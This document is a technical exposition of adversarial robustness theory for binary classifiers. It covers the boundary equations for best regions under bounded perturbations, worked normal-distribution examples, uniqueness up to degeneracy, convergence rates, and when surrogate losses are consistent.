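Knowing that a best region exists doesn't tell us where its boundary lies. On the real line, we can find the boundary by moving one endpoint at a time. Suppose both classes have densities and $A$ consists of intervals that are longer than $2\epsilon$ and more than $2\epsilon$ apart. Near a left endpoint $a$, the adversary can push inputs labelled +1 out of $A$ if they lie below $a+\epsilon$, and it can push inputs labelled −1 into $A$ if they lie above $a-\epsilon$. Moving $a$ to the right by a small $\delta$ therefore adds errors of mass about $p_1(a+\epsilon)\,\delta$ and removes errors of mass about $p_0(a-\epsilon)\,\delta$. In a best region the two must balance wherever the densities are continuous:

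$$p_1(a+\epsilon) = p_0(a-\epsilon).$$

At a right endpoint $b$, the same argument gives $p_1(b-\epsilon) = p_0(b+\epsilon)$. With $\epsilon = 0$, both equations become $p_1 = p_0$, the condition for an ordinary Bayes classifier.

The equations also hold at local maxima of the risk. The second derivative rules these out, because a best region must satisfy $p_1'(a+\epsilon) \ge p_0'(a-\epsilon)$ at a left endpoint and $p_0'(b+\epsilon) \ge p_1'(b-\epsilon)$ at a right endpoint.

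Frank proves that on the line, when both classes have densities, some best region has such long intervals and gaps. We can therefore find a best region by solving the equations, building every region of this form from the solutions, and comparing their risks with those of the two constant classifiers. Where a density jumps, the points at distance $\epsilon$ from the jump are also candidate boundary points.

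In one example, $p_0(x) = (1+x)/6$ and $p_1(x) = (1-x)/3$ on $[-1, 1]$. The equations give one left endpoint, $(1-\epsilon)/3$, and one right endpoint, $b = (1+\epsilon)/3$. The left endpoint fails the second-order condition because $p_1$ falls and $p_0$ rises. The remaining candidates are $(-\infty, b)$ with risk $\tfrac29(1+\epsilon)^2$, the whole line with risk 1/3, and the empty set with risk 2/3. The half-line is best up to $\epsilon = \sqrt{3/2} - 1 \approx 0.225$, and the whole line is best from that value on.

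### Two bell curves

Let the labels be equally likely, with inputs labelled −1 distributed as $N(0,1)$ and inputs labelled +1 as $N(2,1)$. This is the earlier pair of normal distributions, shifted to the right by 1. The equation for a left endpoint becomes $|a+\epsilon-2| = |a-\epsilon|$, and for $\epsilon \ne 1$ its only solution is $a = 1$. The equation for a right endpoint also has the solution 1, but it fails the second-order condition at every radius. The only candidates are therefore $(1, \infty)$ and the two constant classifiers.

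The adversary's best attack on a threshold shifts every input labelled −1 right by $\epsilon$ and every input labelled +1 left by $\epsilon$. The risk of the threshold 1 is therefore $\Phi(\epsilon - 1)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function.

| $\epsilon$ | Risk of the threshold 1 | Smallest risk | Best regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.159 | 0.159 | $(1, \infty)$ |
| 0.5 | 0.309 | 0.309 | $(1, \infty)$ |
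| 0.9 | 0.460 | 0.460 | $(1, \infty)$ |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Every $(a, \infty)$ and both constants |
| 1.5 | 0.691 | 0.5 | Both constants |

Up to $\epsilon = 1$, the ordinary Bayes classifier is also a best region under attack, so robustness does not reduce ordinary accuracy. At $\epsilon = 1$, the shifted classes coincide and the equation holds at every $a$. Above 1, the threshold at 1 still solves the equation but is a local maximum.

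Unequal class frequencies change this. If 70% of the inputs have label −1, the equation gives

$$a = 1 + \frac{\ln(0.7/0.3)}{2(1-\epsilon)}.$$

For $\epsilon < 1$, the classifier with this threshold is the Bayes classifier for the shifted classes, so it has the smallest adversarial risk. The threshold is 1.42 without an attack, 1.85 at $\epsilon = 0.5$ and 3.12 at $\epsilon = 0.8$. At $\epsilon = 0.8$, the classifier almost always predicts −1, and its risk of 0.299 is barely below the constant classifier's 0.3.

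Frank observes that the boundary of a best region often lies within $\epsilon$ of the Bayes boundary, and she applies this to normal distributions with unequal weights. Her proposition requires that, within $2\epsilon$ of the Bayes boundary, one density rises and the other falls. For these distributions, that limits $\epsilon$ to about 0.288. By the formula, the best region's boundary is more than $\epsilon$ from the Bayes boundary once $\epsilon$ exceeds 0.576.

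When the two classes have the same mean, the boundary can move farther than the attack radius. Let the labels be equally likely, with label +1 distributed as $N(0,1)$ and label −1 as $N(0,4)$, which has standard deviation 2. Frank's formula gives a best region $(-b, b)$ with $b \approx 1.36$ without an attack and $b \approx 2.35$ at $\epsilon = 0.5$, so the boundary moves about twice as far as the adversary can move an input.

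### When two best regions count as the same

Without an adversary, we treat two Bayes classifiers as the same if they differ only on a null set of the data distribution. Under attack, this rule can treat regions with different risks as the same, as the earlier example with the deleted rationals showed. It can also treat best regions as different when their differences have no effect on the adversarial loss.

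Frank illustrates the second problem with an example in which inputs labelled −1 have density 1/5 on $[-\tfrac14, \tfrac14]$ and inputs labelled +1 have density 3/5 on the rest of $[-1, 1]$. For $\epsilon$ between 1/8 and 1/4, the whole line is a best region, with risk 0.1, the total mass of label −1. If any part of $[-\tfrac14+\epsilon, \tfrac14-\epsilon]$ is relabelled −1, the adversarial risk stays at 0.1, however irregular that part is. This is because no input labelled +1 can reach the interval, except possibly an endpoint by a move of exactly $\epsilon$, and every input labelled −1 can still reach the positive region.

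Two best regions $A_1$ and $A_2$ are equivalent up to degeneracy if every Borel set between $A_1 \cap A_2$ and $A_1 \cup A_2$ is also a best region. The best region is unique up to degeneracy if all best regions are equivalent in this sense. A set $D$ is degenerate for a best region if relabeling any Borel subset of $D$ still gives a best region. In the example, the central interval is degenerate, and the best region is unique up to degeneracy at every radius.

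Equivalent best regions can still have different ordinary risks. At $\epsilon = 1/8$, giving the whole interval $[-\tfrac18, \tfrac18]$ the label −1 lowers the ordinary risk from 0.1 to 0.05 at no cost in robustness. (Frank gives the general difference as $\tfrac25(1-4\epsilon)$. The correct value is $\tfrac1{10}(1-4\epsilon)$, since her formula gives 0.2 at $\epsilon = 1/8$, twice the total mass of label −1.)

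If the classes have densities and $\epsilon > 0$, each of the following is equivalent to uniqueness up to degeneracy:

- All best regions have the same value of $P_0(A^\epsilon)$.
- Some worst-case pair of attacked distributions puts no mass on points where both labels are equally likely.

The second test is like the rule for ordinary Bayes classifiers, but it uses the attacked data instead of the original data. Frank also proves that two best regions are equivalent exactly when they differ only on a null set of the worst-case attacked distribution. For the bell curves with $\epsilon < 1$, the attacked classes are $N(\epsilon, 1)$ and $N(2-\epsilon, 1)$, whose densities are equal only at 1, so the best region is unique. For $\epsilon \ge 1$, the two constant classifiers are both best, but $P_0(A^\epsilon)$ is 0 for one and 1/2 for the other.

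| Frank's example | Unique up to degeneracy |
|---|---|
| $N(0,1)$ and $N(2,1)$, equal weights | Only for $\epsilon < 1$ |
| Equal means, with label +1 narrower and higher at the centre | For every $\epsilon$ |
| Linear densities on $[-1, 1]$ | For every $\epsilon$ except about 0.225 |
| Label −1 only on $[-\tfrac14, \tfrac14]$, label +1 on both sides | For every $\epsilon$ |
| Uniform on $[-1, 1]$, $\eta$ jumps from 1/4 to 3/4 at 0 | For no $\epsilon > 0$ |

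In the last example, every threshold between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ is best up to $\epsilon = 1/3$, and both constant classifiers are best from there on. The ordinary Bayes classifier is unique in this example, so its uniqueness doesn't carry over to the adversarial problem. In the earlier example with inputs uniform on [0, 4], the best thresholds have risk 0.125 at $\epsilon = 0.25$. They aren't equivalent either, because the region $[1.9, 2] \cup [2.25, \infty)$ lies between two of the best regions but has risk 0.2125.

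Without densities, equivalence up to degeneracy may not be an equivalence relation. For example, with equal point masses at −1 (label −1) and +1 (label +1) and $\epsilon = 1$, the regions $(0, \infty)$, $[0, \infty)$ and $\mathbb{R}$ all have the smallest possible risk, 1/2. The first two are equivalent because they differ only at 0. The last two are equivalent because once 0 is positive, the adversary can already cause an error at −1, so making other points positive adds no risk. But $(0, \infty)$ and $\mathbb{R}$ are not equivalent, because adding only the point −0.5 to $(0, \infty)$ lets the adversary cause errors at both inputs.

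Frank shows that on the line, when the classes have densities, a degenerate interval inside the support of the data has length at most $2\epsilon$. If the support is an interval and both labels are possible at almost every input, a best region can be changed within reach of the data only at its boundary points if it is to remain optimal. Under the same conditions, a larger radius never increases the number of pieces of a best region, provided we choose best regions whose intervals and gaps are longer than $2\epsilon$. If the support has gaps, a whole interval of inputs can be degenerate even where both labels are possible. Computing all equivalence classes in higher dimensions remains an open problem.

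### Best regions at a small radius

In higher dimensions the boundary condition also depends on curvature. Morris and colleagues use the following form for Euclidean balls and a smooth boundary whose curvatures are at most $1/\epsilon$ in absolute value:

$$p_1(x-\epsilon\nu)\prod_{i=1}^{d-1}(1-\kappa_i\epsilon) = p_0(x+\epsilon\nu)\prod_{i=1}^{d-1}(1+\kappa_i\epsilon).$$

Here $\nu$ is the unit normal pointing out of $A$ at the boundary point $x$, and the $\kappa_i$ are the boundary's curvatures, which are positive for a ball. If we push a small patch of the boundary outward, the inner and outer edges of the vulnerable strips move with it. On a ball, the inner edge has a smaller area than the patch and the outer edge a larger one, and the products account for these differences in area.

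Suppose inputs are uniform on the disc of radius 2 in the plane and $\eta(x) = 1 - \|x\|/2$. The Bayes region is the disc of radius 1. For a disc of radius $r$, the curvature is $1/r$, and the condition becomes $r^2 - r + \epsilon + \epsilon^2 = 0$. Its larger solution, which gives the best disc centred at the origin, is

$$r = \tfrac12\Big(1 + \sqrt{1 - 4\epsilon - 4\epsilon^2}\Big) \approx 1 - \epsilon.$$

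At $\epsilon = 0.1$ the radius is 0.874. Shrinking the disc's radius from 1 to this value lowers the adversarial risk from 0.3025 to 0.2992 and raises the ordinary risk from 0.25 to 0.2536.

Morris and colleagues prove that best regions approach the Bayes region $A_0$ at this rate in general, without assuming that the best region has a smooth boundary. They use open balls of any norm and measure the gap by the Hausdorff distance, the largest distance from a point of either set to the other set. Within any bounded part of the space, this distance is

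- at most a constant times $\sqrt\epsilon$ if the boundary of $A_0$ is locally the graph of a Lipschitz function, which allows corners;
- at most a constant times $\epsilon$ if the boundary is also smooth enough, which for Euclidean balls means $C^{1,1}$.

The theorem requires continuous densities whose sum is positive everywhere. Near the boundary of $A_0$, each density must be Lipschitz, and $|p_0 - p_1|$ must grow at least in proportion to the distance from the boundary. The uniform example on [0, 4] fails these conditions because its densities jump. The bound applies to every best region, so all of them must lie close to $A_0$ even if there is more than one.

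Both rates come from comparing a best region with the same region after a ball is removed. Suppose the best region reaches a distance $D$ beyond $A_0$, and a ball of radius $r + \epsilon$ is cut out of it there. Inputs labelled −1 within $r$ of the ball's centre can then no longer reach the region, but inputs labelled +1 become vulnerable in a slightly larger ball, of radius $r + 2\epsilon$. Outside $A_0$, $p_0$ exceeds $p_1$ by at least order $D$. The larger ball's volume is greater by a fraction of about $2d\epsilon/r$. The cut would therefore lower the risk unless $D$ is at most of order $\epsilon + d\epsilon/r$. If the boundary of $A_0$ can have corners, taking $r$ to be about half of $D$ shows that $D$ is at most of order $\sqrt{d\epsilon}$. If the boundary is smooth, a ball of fixed radius fits, so $D$ is at most of order $d\epsilon$.

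An earlier bound by two of the same researchers was of order $\epsilon^{1/(d+2)}$. In ten dimensions, dividing $\epsilon$ by 100 lowers that bound by a factor of only about 1.5, while the new bounds fall by factors of 10 and 100. The constants still depend on the dimension, typically polynomially.

The evidence that the rates can't be improved is heuristic. At a corner of $A_0$ in the plane, rounding off the tip at scale $r$ shortens the perimeter by order $r$, which lowers the adversarial risk by order $\epsilon r$. The rounding also mislabels an area of order $r^2$ in which the densities differ by order $r$, which raises the risk by order $r^3$. These two effects balance when $r$ is of order $\sqrt\epsilon$. This calculation uses an approximation to the risk and considers only regions with a rounded tip.

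The theorem also implies a bound on the lost accuracy. In a bounded part of the space, the points that the two regions label differently lie in a strip along the boundary of $A_0$, and $|p_1 - p_0|$ is at most proportional to the strip's width there. The excess ordinary risk is therefore at most of order $\epsilon^2$ for a smooth boundary and of order $\epsilon$ for a boundary with corners.

### The cost of an attack when learning from data

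Up to a factor of two, the excess adversarial risk over the best ordinary risk is the sum of excess ordinary risk and boundary susceptibility. Zhang and colleagues use this to find how small a learner can make the excess under attack from $n$ random examples. They assume that

- the inputs fill the cube $[0,1]^d$ with a density between two positive constants, and the attack uses Euclidean balls;
- $\eta$ has smoothness $\beta_j$ in coordinate $j$, where a value of 1 means a bounded slope and larger values mean more derivatives;
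- the probability that $|\eta(x) - \tfrac12| \le t$ is at most a constant times $t^\alpha$, so a larger $\alpha$ means fewer ambiguous inputs.

They also restrict the parameters to $\alpha\bar\beta \le d$ and $\alpha\min(1, \beta_+) \le 1$. Here $\bar\beta$ is the harmonic mean of the $\beta_j$, $\beta_+$ is the largest and $\beta_-$ the smallest. Up to constant factors, the best achievable expected excess on the hardest distribution of this kind is

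$$n^{-\bar\beta(1+\alpha)/(2\bar\beta+d)} + \psi(\epsilon).$$

The first term is the usual rate for classification without an attack. The second depends on the roughest direction only.

| Case | $\psi(\epsilon)$ |
|---|---|
| $\alpha\beta_- < 1$ | $\epsilon^{\beta_-(1+\alpha)/(\beta_-+1)}$ |
| $\alpha\beta_- = 1$ and $\beta_- > 1$ | $\epsilon\log(e/\epsilon)$ |
| Otherwise | $\epsilon$ |

More data doesn't reduce $\psi(\epsilon)$. The excess is measured against the best risk without an attack, so on the hardest distributions even a classifier built with full knowledge of the distribution has an excess of order $\psi(\epsilon)$.

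The first case follows from choosing whether to erase or retain a pair of small regions of width $h$. As before, erasing the pair increases the loss by order $h^{\beta_-+1}$ and retaining it increases the loss by order $\epsilon$, so the two increases are equal when $h = \epsilon^{1/(\beta_-+1)}$. The limit on ambiguous inputs allows about $h^{\alpha\beta_- - 1}$ such pairs. Multiplying this number by $\epsilon$ gives $\psi(\epsilon)$.

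To achieve the optimal rate, Zhang and colleagues divide the cube into cells and fit a polynomial to the labels in each. When $\eta$ is equally smooth in all directions, with smoothness $\beta$, the cells must be at least about $\epsilon^{1/(\beta+1)}$ wide. Smaller cells would follow $\eta$ more closely but add boundary, which makes more inputs vulnerable. Because the smoothness is unknown in practice, they choose the cell widths that give the lowest error under attack on held-out examples.

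A classifier with the optimal rate for ordinary risk can therefore have a suboptimal rate under attack. In one example, with $d = 1$, $\beta = 1$, $\alpha = 1/2$ and $\epsilon = n^{-1/2}$, the smallest achievable excess risk under attack is of order $n^{-3/8}$. If the learner must also achieve the optimal ordinary rate of $n^{-1/2}$, it rises to order $n^{-1/3}$. The ratio of the two attack rates, $n^{1/24}$, grows slowly and is about 1.8 at a million examples, ignoring unknown constants.

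Zhang and colleagues also tested their method on 569 breast tumours described by three measurements. Its test error, averaged over 17 radii from 0 to 0.08, was 6.35%. Two adversarially trained neural networks had errors of 6.79% and 7.01%, and two nearest-neighbour methods had 8.92% and 9.61%. The standard errors were about 0.2 percentage points. Having only three measurements favours this approach, because the statistical rate becomes very slow in high dimensions. With $\beta = \alpha = 1$ and $d = 10$, the rate is $n^{-1/6}$, so halving this term takes 64 times as many examples.

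### Training with a surrogate loss

Neural networks are trained by following gradients, and the 0-1 loss has a gradient of zero wherever it has one. Adversarial training therefore replaces it with a continuous, non-increasing function $\phi$ of the score that tends to 0 for large positive scores, and minimises

$$R^\epsilon_\phi(f) = \int \sup_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon} \phi(f(x'))\,dP_1(x) + \int \sup_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon} \phi(-f(x'))\,dP_0(x).$$

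The hinge loss, $\phi(t) = \max(0, 1-t)$, is a common choice. A surrogate $\phi$ is adversarially consistent for a distribution if driving $R^\epsilon_\phi$ to its minimum always drives the adversarial risk to its minimum. Without an adversary, a convex $\phi$ is consistent for all distributions exactly when it has a negative derivative at 0, as the hinge loss does.

Meunier and colleagues showed that, under attack, no convex loss remains consistent for every distribution. *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* adapts their counterexample. Let the labels be equally likely and both classes be uniform on the same ball of radius $\epsilon/2$, so the adversary can move any input to any other point of the ball. Let the score $f_n$ be $-1/n$ at the centre and $1/n$ everywhere else.

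The adversary can move an input labelled +1 to the centre, and an input labelled −1 to a point with score $1/n$. The surrogate loss of every input is therefore $\phi(-1/n)$, which tends to $\phi(0)$. This limit is the minimum surrogate risk, because the classes are identical and convexity gives $\tfrac12\phi(t) + \tfrac12\phi(-t) \ge \phi(0)$ for every score $t$. But every ball contains points classified as +1 and points classified as −1, so the adversarial risk is 1 for every $n$, while a constant classifier has risk 1/2. With the hinge loss and $n = 100$, the surrogate risk is 1.01 and its minimum is 1.

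The failure can also occur with ordinary distributions and without an isolated point. Suppose the two classes are distributed as $N(0,1)$ and $N(2,1)$, with $\epsilon = 1.5$, and let $f_n$ be $1/n$ above 1 and $-1/n$ elsewhere. The adversary can make the two classes identical, so for any convex loss the smallest surrogate risk is again $\phi(0)$, and the surrogate risk of $f_n$ approaches it as $n$ grows. But the adversarial risk of $f_n$ is 0.691 for every $n$, while that of a constant classifier is 0.5.

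In both cases the scores approach zero, where a tiny change in the score flips the label but hardly affects the loss. *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* proves that a loss is adversarially consistent for every distribution exactly when

$$\inf_t \tfrac12\big[\phi(t) + \phi(-t)\big] < \phi(0).$$

This means that when both labels are equally likely, a score of zero has a higher expected loss than some nonzero score. The ρ-margin loss, $\min(1, \max(0, 1 - t/\rho))$, satisfies the condition, since the left side is 1/2 and $\phi(0) = 1$. So does the shifted sigmoid $1/(1 + e^{t-\tau})$ with $\tau > 0$. For $\tau = 0$ both sides are 1/2, and the condition fails. It also fails for every convex loss, so guaranteed consistency requires a nonconvex surrogate, which is harder to minimise.

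A convex loss can still be consistent for a particular distribution. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* proves that, for data with a density, the loss is consistent if and only if the best region is unique up to degeneracy. The hinge loss is thus consistent for the bell curves when $\epsilon < 1$ and inconsistent when $\epsilon \ge 1$. For the example in which $\eta$ jumps from 1/4 to 3/4, it is inconsistent at every positive radius.

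The loss must also be consistent without an adversary, a condition the printed theorem omits. The perceptron loss $\max(0, -t)$ meets the theorem's stated assumptions, but a score of 0 everywhere achieves its minimum value of 0, and that score gives a constant classifier even when a threshold classifier is better.

Consistency concerns the limit. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) bounds how far the adversarial risk can be from its minimum when training stops early. Suppose that, under some worst-case attack on the surrogate, the probability of label +1 at almost every attacked input differs from 1/2 by at least $\delta$. With the hinge loss, the excess adversarial risk is then at most

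$$\frac{3+\sqrt5}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{2\delta} \approx \frac{1.31}{\delta}$$

times the excess surrogate risk. For $\delta = 1/4$ the factor is about 5.2, so training to within 0.01 of the smallest surrogate risk guarantees an adversarial risk within about 0.052 of the best. If the smallest adversarial risk is 0, the factor for the hinge loss is 1. For the ρ-margin loss, a sharper bound gives a factor of 1 on every distribution.

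The condition on $\delta$ applies to the attacked data. In the example where $\eta$ jumps from 1/4 to 3/4, the original data satisfy it with $\delta = 1/4$, but the attacked data don't satisfy it for any positive $\delta$. It is an open question which original distributions guarantee that the attacked data satisfy the condition.

A third bound covers every distribution that has a density and a best region unique up to degeneracy. It depends on how much of the attacked data has a label probability near 1/2, and it can be very weak. For equally likely classes $N(0,1)$ and $N(1,1)$ with $\epsilon = 0.25$ and the hinge loss, an excess surrogate risk of 0.01 gives a bound above 1, which is useless because the adversarial risk can't exceed 1. The excess surrogate risk must fall to about 0.000004 for the bound to guarantee an adversarial risk within 0.1 of the best. Some of the constants appear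 to come from the method of proof, and nobody has yet shown how much they can be improved.
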